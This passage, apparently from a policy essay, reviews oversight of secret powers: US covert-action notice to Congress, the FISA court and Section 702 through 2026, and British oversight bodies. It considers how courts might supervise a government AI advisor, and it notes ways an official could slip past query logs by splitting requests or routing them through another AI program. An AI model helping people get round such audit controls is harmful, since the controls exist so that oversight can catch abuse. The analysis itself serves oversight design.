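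The new system soon failed over Nicaragua, where the CIA was backing the Contras, rebels fighting the left-wing Sandinista government. Early in 1984 the agency mined Nicaraguan harbours. William Casey, Ronald Reagan's CIA director, had told the Senate committee about the mines in a single sentence of a long briefing. Its chairman, Barry Goldwater, sent Casey a furious letter when he understood what had happened. Casey then signed the Casey Accords, an informal agreement with the committee on how he would report covert action.

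In 1986 Casey signed an addendum promising the committee advance notice whenever the government was about to supply significant military equipment for the first time in an ongoing operation. At the time, he was hiding the supply of missiles to Iran from the same committee. Reagan had reportedly signed the finding that authorised the secret transfer, dated 17 January 1986, several months before the addendum (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

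Reagan's officials hoped that selling missiles to Iran would win the release of American hostages in Lebanon. In the January 1986 finding, Reagan told Casey not to inform Congress. Israel had already sent American-made missiles to Iran in 1985 with Washington's agreement, and the CIA had helped with one delivery without a finding. That December, Reagan signed a finding meant to approve the CIA's help retroactively, which his national security adviser, John Poindexter, later destroyed. Meanwhile, the president's National Security Council staff diverted some of the profits to the Contras, although Congress had cut off military aid to them. The committees learned of the January finding in November 1986, ten months after Reagan signed it and only after a Lebanese magazine had exposed the dealings.

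Congress's response, the Intelligence Authorization Act of 1991, reads almost like a list of what had gone wrong:

- Findings must be in writing and cannot approve past conduct.
- The rules apply to any "entity" of the government, which closes off the argument that the White House staff is not an intelligence agency.
- The president must disclose the use of outsiders, such as the Israelis and the private arms dealers who had carried out much of the Iran operation.
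- No agency may spend money from any source on a covert action without a finding, so arms profits count as well as appropriations.
- The duty to keep the committees informed, which had rested on the CIA director and the agency heads, now rests on the president as well.

The Act did least to limit delay. In December 1986 the Justice Department had advised that the word "timely" gave the president almost unlimited discretion over when to tell Congress. Many legislators wanted a firm 48-hour limit, but President George H. W. Bush maintained that the Constitution allowed him to wait longer in rare cases. He said he expected to give notice within a few days, and the committees recorded that they understood "timely" to mean that. The statute still sets no deadline that a ten-month delay would clearly violate.

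There is a serious argument for not setting a fixed deadline for notifying Congress. In January 1980 CIA officers smuggled six American diplomats out of Tehran with Canadian help, and the Carter administration told the committees only afterwards. A leak could have killed the diplomats and the officers, and the need for secrecy ended once they were home. A short delay to protect lives is easy to defend. But that argument doesn't cover the 1986 arms sales to Iran, when secrecy also protected the president from members of Congress who would have objected to the policy.

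### What the committees can do once told

They can object, and a president may listen, if only because he needs the same people to pass his intelligence budget.

If the president does not listen to a member's objections, the member can go public at some risk. The Constitution protects what members say during legislative business, but not a private call to a reporter, and either house can punish members for breaking its secrecy rules. In 1995 Robert Torricelli, a member of the House intelligence committee, revealed that a Guatemalan colonel linked to the killing of an American innkeeper had been a paid CIA source. The House ethics committee did not punish him. Senate rules also allow the intelligence committee to ask the full Senate to publish a secret over the president's objection. The decision then no longer rests with a few members, but a majority of the Senate must be willing to share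 the blame.

The committees' strongest power is control over funding. An agency cannot spend money on an intelligence activity that Congress has refused to fund. Each year the two committees authorise the national intelligence budget, which CNAS's *Intelligence Oversight Priorities for the 116th Congress* (2019) put at over $59 billion. Most of their instructions are in a classified annex to the yearly authorisation act. According to Ross, the annex is technically not law, but the agencies treat it as if it were. The committees can also use the act to change the notice rules, as they did in 1991 and 2010. These methods are slow, however, and the president can veto a statutory ban on an operation, so stopping a determined president may take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

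Ross is more worried about capacity. When he wrote, the committees had roughly as many staff as in 1987, although Congress and the executive had since created five more intelligence agencies. The intelligence budget was more than 18,000 times that of the House committee. Because the agencies cleared only some aides for each subject, often fewer than ten could oversee it. The executive also decided whether a matter went to the Gang of Eight, to the members without their staff, or to some other group. Ross proposed keeping Gang of Eight briefings for exceptional cases and giving staff the same access as the members they serve.

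Cutting off funds works best against operations that need a lot of money. Congress could refuse to fund an AI advisor, or forbid a particular use of one in a spending bill, which would make it unlawful for officials to do that work on government time. But the committees would have trouble noticing violations of the ban. A proxy war requires arms and aircraft that show up in the accounts, while asking one more question of a system Congress has already funded costs almost nothing.

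### Cases in which notice changed a plan

Angola is the clearest example. In 1975 Gerald Ford secretly authorised arms and money for two factions in the country's civil war, and the CIA briefed the committees as Hughes-Ryan required. Dick Clark, who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on Africa, opposed the programme. In December the Senate voted 54 to 22 to cut off the money, the House agreed the next month, and Ford reluctantly signed the bill. The notice law was only partly responsible for the cutoff, because newspapers had exposed the programme just before the Senate voted, which let senators debate it in public.

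The result in Nicaragua was more mixed. Congress knew about the Contra programme and restricted it repeatedly, beginning in December 1982 with a House vote of 411 to 0 against spending money to overthrow the Nicaraguan government. By late 1984 it had cut off military aid entirely. The cutoff worked on the CIA, the agency the committees were watching, which stopped paying for the war. White House staff then raised the money from foreign governments, private donors and Iran.

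Private objections can sometimes work too. Time magazine reported in 2004 that the Bush administration had scaled back a plan for the CIA to help favoured candidates in Iraq's first elections after members of both parties objected, among them Nancy Pelosi, then the House minority leader. If the report is right, the objections worked without a vote or a public statement. Such successes are hard to count, since both sides have reason to keep quiet about them, and nobody can count the plans that officials never proposed because they would have had to explain them to the committees. Robert Gates, who became Casey's deputy in 1986 and later ran the CIA himself, claimed in 1993 that intelligence officers regarded congressional oversight as protection against presidents who might misuse the agency. A CIA director has an interest in saying so, but an officer who receives a dubious order could plausibly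 find it useful to reply that the committees will have to hear about it.

In other cases, Congress reportedly received no notice. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a 72-hour notice rule for autonomous cyber weapons, states that no congressional committee was told about Stuxnet before its release. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The claim relies on reporting by the journalist David Sanger and deserves some caution, because a briefing to the Gang of Eight would have left no public trace.

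### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

Recent disputes have mostly concerned open military action, which the covert action rules do not cover. Administrations have nevertheless found it convenient to brief the Gang of Eight on war plans. When American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the administration told senior Republicans beforehand but, according to press reports, not Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the leading Democrats on the Senate and House intelligence committees. Days later an early damage assessment leaked, and officials said they would share less classified material with Congress. In October the administration briefed only Republican senators on its strikes against boats it accused of carrying drugs, and Warner protested.

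In January 2026 the Gang of Eight was briefed on the capture of Nicolás Maduro after American forces had carried it out, according to Mint's *What is the Gang of Eight?*. On 24 February, Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefed the group about a possible attack on Iran, four days before the United States and Israel attacked. The New Civil Rights Movement's *Top Dems Sound Alarm After Intel Briefing* (2026), an account from a partisan site, quotes Himes as saying after the briefing that he had not heard "a single good reason" for launching another war in the Middle East at that moment. Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, said that the administration had to make its case to the public. The White House press secretary said that Rubio had telephoned all eight members before the attack and reached seven.

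That notice came earlier than the 48-hour military rules require. The Democrats who received it could object only in general terms because they could not repeat what they had heard, and their objections had no effect visible to outsiders. In February they complained about the decision to go to war, and a briefing gives them no share in that decision.

Republicans have also had trouble getting information from the CIA. In May a CIA officer, James Erdman, testified under subpoena to the Senate Homeland Security committee that the agency had taken back 40 boxes of files on the Kennedy assassination and on MK-Ultra, its old programme of mind-control experiments, while the Director of National Intelligence was preparing to declassify them. Blaze Media's *Inside the Langley showdown over JFK and MK-Ultra secrets* (2026), a column sympathetic to the agency's critics, describes a visit to CIA headquarters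 by two House Republicans, Anna Paulina Luna and Eric Burlison, to ask about the files. They had to surrender their phones and could not bring aides or notepads. They expected to meet the CIA's director but met its archivist, who denied that the agency had taken anything back. The CIA said it had handed over about 300 boxes and was still processing another 42 elsewhere. The law gives the intelligence committees the firmest right to documents, and neither the Homeland Security committee nor the declassification task force that Luna chairs is one of them.

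The elections of November 2026 will change who can press these complaints. In *After Good Faith*, published on the legal site Lawfare six days after the vote, Curlee (2026) urges the new Congress to demand answers about what she calls an assault on the intelligence community. From January, Democrats will chair the intelligence committees, which will give them control of hearings, subpoenas and the first draft of the authorisation act. The Gang of Eight will still have four members from each party, and the president will still decide when to tell them and whether to tell anyone else.

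## Prior approval by the FISA court

Notice to Congress leaves the decision with the president, but the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) requires a judge of the FISA court to approve most wiretapping for intelligence purposes inside the United States before it begins. The court rules in secret on secret files, so its record is the best American evidence of how prior approval might work for a national AI advisor.

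### Who sits on the court and who appears before it

The court consists of eleven federal district judges, who keep their ordinary caseloads and take turns on duty in Washington. The Chief Justice of the United States chooses them for terms of up to seven years, without a Senate vote. Critics object to giving one person so much influence over a secret court. In mid-2013, for example, Republican presidents had appointed ten of the eleven judges to the federal bench. Three more judges form a Court of Review, which hears appeals.

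Normally only the government appears before the court, because warning a target would defeat the surveillance. Ordinary search warrants work the same way, but the subject of a search usually finds out and can challenge the warrant afterwards. FISA targets seldom can, because the government must tell them only if it intends to use the material against them in legal proceedings. It gave such notice in six criminal cases in 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). Companies that receive orders can object. Yahoo did so in 2008, but the court and then the Court of Review ruled against it.

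The court's staff lawyers do some of the work that an opposing lawyer would do. The government must submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A staff lawyer reads it, questions the Justice Department and briefs the judge, who may tell the government that she will deny the request as it stands. The government can then add facts, narrow the request or drop it.

In 2015, after Edward Snowden's disclosures, Congress added outside advisers, called amici curiae ("friends of the court"), to the FISA court. They are experts in privacy, intelligence collection or communications technology. The court must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless it issues a finding that this would be inappropriate. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts must report the number of appointments and such findings each year in its *Director's Report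 on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*.

An adviser can argue for privacy or explain how a system works, but does not represent the target and has no right of appeal. Most applications raise no new legal question, so no adviser sees them. In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to bring advisers into politically sensitive cases, such as those involving candidates or news organisations, but the bill stalled in the House.

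### What an application must show

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) sets out what an application for an individual order must contain. A federal officer, with the attorney general's approval, must supply:

- the target's identity, if known, or a description
- a sworn statement of the facts that lead the officer to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the phone line or account in question
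- procedures for limiting what the agency collects and keeps about Americans, known as minimisation procedures
- the information sought, the type of communications and the length of the surveillance

The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. "Agent of a foreign power" includes spies and members of foreign terrorist groups, but FISA forbids a judge to put an American in that category solely for speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the government must apply again to extend it. In an emergency, the attorney general can start surveillance at once but must apply for an order within seven days.

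The judge therefore decides a fairly narrow question about one person or organisation. She does not have to predict what the wiretap will pick up or whether the government will use it wisely.

### Section 702 and approval by the year

Under Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, the court approves a yearly programme instead of issuing individual orders. The section lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners whom they reasonably believe to be abroad, with compulsory help from American phone and internet companies. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence send the court certifications each year that name the categories of foreign intelligence the agencies may collect. They also submit rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collect.

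The judge reviews these rules but does not see the targets' names. According to Brookings, a research institute, the targeting rules must be "reasonably designed" to reach only people abroad and to avoid intentionally collecting purely domestic messages. The judge must also decide whether the rules satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. If the judge approves the rules, the programme can run for up to a year, and analysts choose the targets. ODNI estimates that the programme had 349,823 targets in 2025. The individual orders for electronic surveillance covered between 500 and 999 people that year.

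The categories can grow. In April 2025 the court approved a certification aimed at the international drug trade, a year after Congress added that subject to the legal definition of foreign intelligence.

When Americans write to a foreign target, their messages end up in the same database. FBI agents can search it for a particular American by name, phone number or email address without a warrant. These searches, which the agencies call queries, have caused most of the recent argument over Section 702, and they are the closest thing in existing law to asking an advisor a question.

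### How often the court refuses

The best-known criticism of the court is that it is a rubber stamp. IVN (2016), a news site, repeated the usual figures of 38,365 approvals and a dozen rejections from 1979 to 2015, a rejection rate of 0.031 per cent. The count of rejections omits five from 2015, but they hardly weaken the criticism. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, compiled from official reports, shows no refusals before 2003.

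Until 2016, the Justice Department counted only final applications. Since then, its letters have also included the courts' own count, which starts from the proposed applications submitted to the court a week before the final ones. The totals below add up EPIC's yearly figures, which end in 2023, and take 2025 from the letter that the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) sent to Congress in April.

| Years | Basis of the count | Applications | Orders the court modified | Refusals, whole or partial |
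|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–2002 | Final | 15,247 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| 2003–2015 | Final | 22,922 | 626 (2.7%) | 17 (0.07%) |
| 2016–2023 | Proposed | 6,463 | 1,515 (23%) | 319 (5%) |
| 2025 | Proposed | 257 | 82 (32%) | 18 (7%) |

The two methods give very different results for 2025. By the older count, the government filed 254 final applications, 250 of them for electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250 and modified eight, and the government withdrew none. By the courts' count, the judges granted 157 of 257 proposals as submitted, modified 82, refused 15 in part and refused three outright.

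The older figures could leave out a refusal. In 2003, according to an earlier edition of EPIC's table, the court turned down an application, then approved amended orders that the government submitted later the same day. The Justice Department counted that as an approval.

Conor Clarke argued in a 2014 essay, *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, that we can infer little about a court's strictness from a high approval rate when only one side appears and that side chooses which cases to bring. Government lawyers apply to the same court regularly and know its standard, so they have good reason to drop or repair a weak request before a judge rules on it. A strict court and a lax one could both approve nearly everything. Approval rates are also high for ordinary criminal wiretaps. Reggie Walton, then the FISA court's presiding judge, told Congress in 2013 that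 courts had refused only five of 13,593 applications for them between 2008 and 2012.

Walton also reported that over three months in 2013 the court's questions led to substantive changes in more than 24 per cent of applications. The official figures for that year show changes in about 2 per cent. His number is close to the 23 per cent that the courts themselves later counted, which is good evidence that the old statistics missed most of the court's influence.

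This answers the usual charge but doesn't show that the court is strict. The figures don't measure how much each modification mattered, and removing a target is a much bigger change than shortening an order by a few weeks. The comparison with criminal wiretaps is also less reassuring than it looks, because criminal defendants can later challenge a bad wiretap in open court.

The number of applications has fallen by more than 80 per cent since 2016. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania dates the general decline in the use of these powers to 2019 and found that it sped up over the next two years. ODNI warns that priorities, world events and technology all affect the numbers, so the fall could reflect greater caution after the scandals of those years or a change in the agencies' work.

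### When the judges had the wrong facts

The court's worst failures were approvals that relied on what the government told it. In January 2009 the Justice Department disclosed that the NSA had been breaking the court's rules for the bulk telephone-records programme since the court first approved it in 2006. Analysts were supposed to search the records only for numbers they had specific reasons to link to terrorism, but the NSA had been automatically checking incoming records against an alert list of nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which met that test. Judges had renewed the programme every few months based on the government's inaccurate descriptions of it.

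Walton wrote in March 2009 that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively". The NSA said this was because no single person there had a complete technical understanding of the system. Walton let the programme continue, but for about six months he required the agency to get the court's permission for each search, except when lives were in immediate danger.

In a second case, in October 2011, Judge John Bates ruled on a form of Section 702 collection that picked up bundles of internet messages along with the one the NSA wanted. The agency had not told the court about the bundles when the court first approved the programme. Bates estimated that the NSA was gathering tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, and he found that its rules for handling the messages violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. He noted that this was the third time in under three years that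 the government had admitted to a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme. The NSA tightened its rules, and he approved them the following month.

Individual orders have a better reputation, but the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, damaged it badly. In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications, which four different judges had approved. The FBI had not told the court that Page had been in approved contact with the CIA, and an FBI lawyer, who later pleaded guilty, had altered an email about this. The Justice Department conceded that the last two applications had lacked probable cause. Horowitz found no evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open the investigation.

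Horowitz then audited 29 other applications to see whether the Page case was unusual. The FBI could not find the supporting file for four of them, and the other 25 had an average of about 20 apparent errors or unsupported statements each. The Justice Department rechecked all 29 and reported that only two of the errors were material and that neither would have changed the court's decision. The Page case therefore looks much worse than the average, though the paperwork was careless throughout. Neither the judges nor the staff lawyers could have seen these problems from the applications alone, because the contrary evidence was in the FBI's files.

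In April 2022 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described "persistent and widespread" violations by the FBI of the rules for searching Section 702 data. Locke Step's pseudonymous newsletter, *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, gives the figure the press drew from the ruling, more than 278,000 improper searches. They included searches for people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the attack on the Capitol and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The court nonetheless approved that year's certifications, subject to reporting and other requirements. The judge relied on reforms the FBI had begun and warned that he might have to cut the number of agents with access if the reforms failed.

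These cases weaken the charge that the court is a rubber stamp, because the judges were angry and imposed real conditions once they knew the facts. But they also strengthen it, because the judges depended on others for those facts. The government confessed in 2009 and 2011, and in Page's case an inspector general with access to the files read them.

### The 2024 amendments

In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and rewrote many related rules. Some changes deal directly with the Page case. According to ODNI's summary, an application must now include any significant evidence in the target's favour and be certified as accurate and complete. The officer must disclose the source of any political material or press report the application uses, and supply corroboration. The same judge should normally hear every request to extend surveillance of an American. The court must appoint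 lawyers to scrutinise applications, and certain members of Congress can attend its proceedings.

Other changes restrict FBI searches for Americans in the Section 702 data:

- Agents must complete yearly training and deliberately choose to include the Section 702 data in a search.
- They must write down a reason and get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval beforehand.
- The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days.
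- The FBI must generally tell congressional leaders, and the member concerned, when it searches for a member of Congress.
- Searches meant only to find evidence of crime are forbidden, with limited exceptions.

The House rejected a general warrant requirement in a 212–212 tie. Many of the new rules put into law what the FBI had already begun to do. Its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to the official figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026) counts 56 changes in the 2024 law and finds that supporters and critics disagree on how to interpret the numbers since then.

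Part of the difficulty may lie in which searches the FBI counts. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion piece by a critic of the programme, draws on press reports of an unpublished 2026 ruling. The court reportedly criticised agencies for using filtering tools to narrow a broad search down to particular people, including Americans, without logging this as a separate search. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has told Congress that over 99 per cent of the bureau's searches are compliant. The court's criticism and Patel's figure could both be correct if the figure covers only the searches that agents logged.

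### The 2026 lapse

The two-year renewal of Section 702 ran out in April 2026. Congress passed short extensions while members argued over a warrant requirement, and President Trump made agreement harder by naming Bill Pulte, a housing official and loyal supporter, as acting Director of National Intelligence. On 11 June the House rejected a further three-week extension, 198 to 218. Section 702 expired the next day, for the first time since 2008, as EPIC had predicted in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

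The surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed because the court had approved new certifications in March, and the law keeps existing orders in force until they expire on 17 March 2027. The court still supervises the programme and can still compel companies to cooperate. Before the lapse, News From The States quoted Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, warning that it was dangerous to assume the programme would keep working smoothly. In November Jay Clayton, by then the Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* He still wanted a quick renewal in case companies began to refuse to cooperate.

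The March ruling remained secret in early December. Senators from both parties had asked the government in the spring to publish it within 15 days. The 2024 law sets a 180-day deadline for reviewing important rulings for release, which passed in September for the March ruling. Congress has therefore been debating whether to renew a programme while the public cannot read the court's latest judgement on it.

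After the November elections, the attorney general, Clayton and the CIA's director asked Congress to renew the surveillance powers before the Democrats take over. The next Congress would probably impose stronger warrant rules, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). Some senior Democrats also want renewal now, including Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House intelligence committee and has urged Republicans to complete it. Senator Ron Wyden, however, told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether to put the renewal into the yearly defence bill, which would avoid a separate vote on warrants.

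If nothing passes by March, the agencies will generally need an individual order for each target whose communications they collect inside the United States. The court handled 257 proposals for such orders in 2025, so it could not take on anywhere near 350,000 targets. In June Grassley and Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. George W. Bush bypassed the court in 2001 when he authorised the NSA's warrantless eavesdropping.

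### A warrant for questions

The dispute over FBI searches is already about whether officials should need a warrant to query messages the government lawfully holds. Reformers want a judge to approve searches for a particular American. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that such a search is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, and a trial judge later ruled that some of the searches in that case had been unconstitutional. Officials reply that the data was collected legally and that many searches are meant to protect the American concerned, for instance as the target of foreign hackers. A judge could hardly find probable cause against a victim. That is a strong objection to requiring probable cause for every search, though Congress could write an exception for victims.

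A law on a national AI advisor could have judges approve individual questions, much as they approve individual FISA orders. The test question from the first section, about which people in lawfully held records are likely to leak secrets, comes closest to an FBI search. But the advisor would supply the names that an FBI agent starts with, so a judge could not find probable cause against particular people beforehand. She would instead have to decide whether there had been a leak, whose records were relevant and how far to trust the system's guesses.

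A judge would need to understand error rates to decide whether the advisor's suspicions justified a wiretap. Suppose that an agency has 10,000 employees, ten of whom are leaking, and that the advisor correctly flags nine of them but also flags one in every hundred innocent people. The list would have about 109 names, and only about 8 per cent of them would be leakers. Although the system sounds 99 per cent accurate, its list would give the judge no good reason to tap any particular employee's phone.

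The other two test questions fit the model worse. To rule on a question about destabilising a foreign currency, a judge would have to weigh foreign policy, which judges usually leave to the executive. A question about defeating a bill's opponents might produce a speech or a blackmail plan, and the judge could not tell which until the advisor had answered. The court could seal the answer and let her read it before releasing it to the official, but she would then have to spot any harmful step in a plan from a system that plans better than she does. A technical adviser and a second AI system that the executive did not control might help her.

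Approving questions one at a time would also be slow. People question an advisor in conversation, where each answer prompts the next question, and the FISA court normally requires a week's notice. The court did rule on individual searches in 2009, but the judge only had to check the reasons for suspecting a phone number. Something similar could work for a small class of questions, such as requests for adverse information about identifiable Americans.

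Judges could approve categories of question instead, as they approve Section 702 certifications. A law might allow questions about foreign military forces and forbid questions about how to win an election. The judge would no longer need to assess each question, but she would have to understand how the government sorted them and how often it made mistakes. She could ask for test results, for example from a thousand sample questions that outside experts had sorted. The greater weakness is that a harmful question can fall within a legitimate category. The search for leakers counts as counterintelligence, and an official could file the question about the bill under legislative affairs.

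Rules for users would require the least judgement about the questions themselves. A court could approve requirements for training, a written reason, a second person's consent and a later audit, much like the rules that now govern FBI searches. The judge would have to understand the software, especially what it records. The reported problem with filtering tools would be worse with an advisor. An official could ask for a harmless summary of a thousand personnel files and then ask the system to sort the people in it by resentment towards the president, or have another AI program ask for him. A rule covering "questions" would need to define the term, and the judge would need to know whether the query log captured every step.

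Locke Step makes a good argument for requiring more than a log. Investigators could count the errors in the Page applications because an officer had sworn to the contents, whereas an agent who searches a database leaves only a log entry, with no sworn statement. Requiring a signed statement of purpose before any sensitive question to an advisor would likewise let investigators check the stated purpose against the facts and let prosecutors charge anyone who lied. But the FBI's system also depends on a supervisor or lawyer who can refuse a request. A president who asks the question himself has no supervisor, and the lawyers who might object work for him.

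## Parliamentary committees and expert review bodies outside the United States

FISA court judges also hear ordinary cases, and members of the congressional committees have other work. Britain, Germany, Canada and Australia also rely partly on politicians with other duties to oversee secret capabilities, but each has added specialists who can review files without first receiving a complaint. American inspectors general do similar work, but they are part of the executive branch and a president can dismiss them.

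The politicians mostly examine policy, spending and past scandals, and tell the public what secrecy allows. The specialists check whether particular operations are lawful, and some of them must consent before an operation starts. The main bodies are these:

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it may demand | Who can refuse or redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Intelligence and Security Committee | Prime minister nominates, each House appoints | Information from the agencies | Ministers can refuse; the prime minister can cut reports |
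| UK: judicial commissioners | Prime minister, on the recommendation of senior judges and a minister | Any document they need | The prime minister can cut the annual report |
| UK: Investigatory Powers Tribunal | The monarch, on ministers' advice | Agency files relevant to a complaint | Agencies can keep evidence from the complainant |
| Germany: parliamentary panel | The Bundestag elects them | Files, interviews, site visits | The government can refuse, with reasons |
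| Germany: Independent Control Council | The panel elects its judges from nominees of the federal courts | Files and systems of the foreign intelligence service | Secrecy rules limit what it can publish |
| Canada: NSICOP (committee of parliamentarians) | Prime minister, after consulting other parties | Classified material from any department | Ministers can refuse some of it; the prime minister can order cuts |
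| Canada: NSIRA (review agency) | Cabinet, after the prime minister consults other parties | Everything except cabinet secrets | Officials can seek cuts before publication |
| Canada: Intelligence Commissioner | Cabinet, from retired judges | What the minister had to hand when deciding | The government can seek cuts to published decisions |
| Australia: joint committee | Government nominates, each House appoints | Evidence on spending and administration | Ministers can block evidence |
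| Australia: Inspector-General | Governor-General, on the government's advice | Documents, sworn testimony, entry to premises | The prime minister can cut the version Parliament sees |

### Britain's committee and its complaints

The UK Parliament's *Justice and Security Act 2013* gives the Intelligence and Security Committee nine members from both Houses, none of them ministers. Only people nominated by the prime minister, who must first consult the leader of the opposition, can join. The members choose their own chair, which has proved a safeguard. In July 2020 they rejected Boris Johnson's preferred candidate and elected another Conservative, Julian Lewis, whom Johnson then expelled from the parliamentary party. Within a week the committee published its report on Russian interference, which Johnson had failed to clear before the general election of December 2019.

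Before the committee publishes a report, the agencies can ask it to remove material. If the committee refuses and an agency believes publication would cause serious damage, the agency's head must argue the case in person. The prime minister then makes the final decision, but the committee marks every cut with asterisks to show readers where material was removed.

The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) is mostly about the government's control over the committee's own staff, who are employed by the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Since 2013 the committee has also overseen two Cabinet Office units, and both sides agreed then that the committee's staff would have to leave the department. According to the report, the government ignored its promises to protect the staff in the meantime, and they came under "exceptional pressure".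 In a press notice in May 2025, the Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) had described the safeguards as "comprehensively dismantled".

In 2013 the UK government and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee agreed that the committee would have about 15 staff and £1.84 million a year. By 2024/25 the Cabinet Office had cut this to nine staff and £1.425 million. Over the same period the Home Office's security group grew from just over 500 staff to 1,229, and the bodies the committee oversees now spend an extra £3 billion a year. The committee admits that at times it could not perform its statutory functions. No prime minister had met it since December 2014, although Keir Starmer offered a meeting after the 2024 election.

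This is the committee's own account, and it has a reason to complain because it is asking for money, but the figures are easy to check and the complaint comes from both Conservative and Labour chairmen. Julian Lewis told the Commons in February 2026 that the committee had worried about the Cabinet Office's dominant role when he chaired it under Conservative governments. His Labour successor, Kevan Jones, now Lord Beamish, signed the report. Ministers promised 15 extra posts, and officials confirmed the promise in writing in May 2025. Parliament will probably have to amend the 2013 Act to make the committee fully independent.

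The committee's remit has also shrunk in practice. A memorandum of understanding with the prime minister lists the organisations it may examine. Since 2018 the government has spread security work to departments that are not on the list, such as Business and Education. The memorandum hasn't changed since 2013, although ministers added the National Cyber Force, Britain's military and intelligence hacking unit, by letter in 2020.

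The committee had an unusual success this year. In February 2026 the Commons demanded the government's papers on the appointment of Peter Mandelson, whom Starmer had sacked as ambassador to Washington. This time the committee decided what the government could black out in 337 documents for national security. *Redactions to Mandelson files 'too broad', says watchdog* (Paul, LBC) reports that the committee also objected that officials had cut far too much on other grounds and had withheld a security vetting file without authority. The committee said it was appalling that decisions lacked an audit trail and that ministers and officials relied heavily on WhatsApp.

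In November the Cabinet Office's most senior official, Catherine Little (2026), told the committee in a letter that it would also receive the proposed national security redactions to another batch of papers. A Commons vote can therefore reverse the usual order, in which the prime minister redacts what the committee writes. But ministers still chose which papers the committee saw, and the vetting file was not among them.

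### Britain's judges and inspectors

In Britain, a minister authorises warrants for the most intrusive surveillance, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve them before they take effect. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, leads these judges and an office of inspectors and other staff known as IPCO.

IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records that the office authorised more than 300,000 applications and warrants that year. Most were police requests for phone and internet records, which trained staff decide without a judge. The office carried out 393 inspections among about 600 public authorities. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) notes that the judges refused few applications, as in earlier years.

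Inspectors examine operations that are still running. An undercover officer's deployment must be renewed after a year. Inspectors review each one at about nine months and write a report, and a judicial commissioner then decides whether it can continue. In 2024 there were more than ten such renewals a month. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to show Leveson certain assessments, the first such refusal by any public authority. Leveson challenged the refusal and received the documents in September 2024.

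IPCO has started to deal with AI by defining which uses fall within its remit, and its inspectors have a framework for spotting them. A separate framework, which IPCO (2025) announced that spring, helps officials judge whether a particular model is a justified way to reach their goal. The government has cut the office's budget for 2025/26 by about 4 per cent, to £15.31 million, and IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

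The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints against the British intelligence agencies, and complainants need not prove that they were watched. A serious recent failure of British oversight involved a case brought by a woman known as Beth. She complained about her former partner, an MI5 informant with neo-Nazi views whom the courts called Agent X. MI5 told the judges that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying that he worked for it. But an MI5 officer had told a BBC journalist that he did, and the BBC had a recording that proved it.

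According to Starmer's statement *Provision of False Evidence by MI5* (2025), the High Court concluded in July 2025 that MI5 had misled the court, the tribunal, the commissioner and the special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers acting for people shut out of secret hearings. Starmer ordered an investigation, led by Leveson's deputy, Sir John Goldring. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises his findings of "serious and systemic failures".

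MI5 had twice wrongly assured IPCO that it had kept to the policy, although its own file on Agent X contained evidence that should have raised doubts. Working from the file in 2022, IPCO's inspectors had found serious faults in MI5's handling of the informant and forced changes. But they accepted MI5's account of a conversation until a journalist who had taken part in it showed it was wrong.

The consequences have been modest. MI5 apologised and paid Beth compensation, and the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised stronger oversight, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026). The High Court ruled on 3 November that neither MI5 nor its staff would face contempt of court proceedings, according to The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026).

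### Germany's panel and its new council

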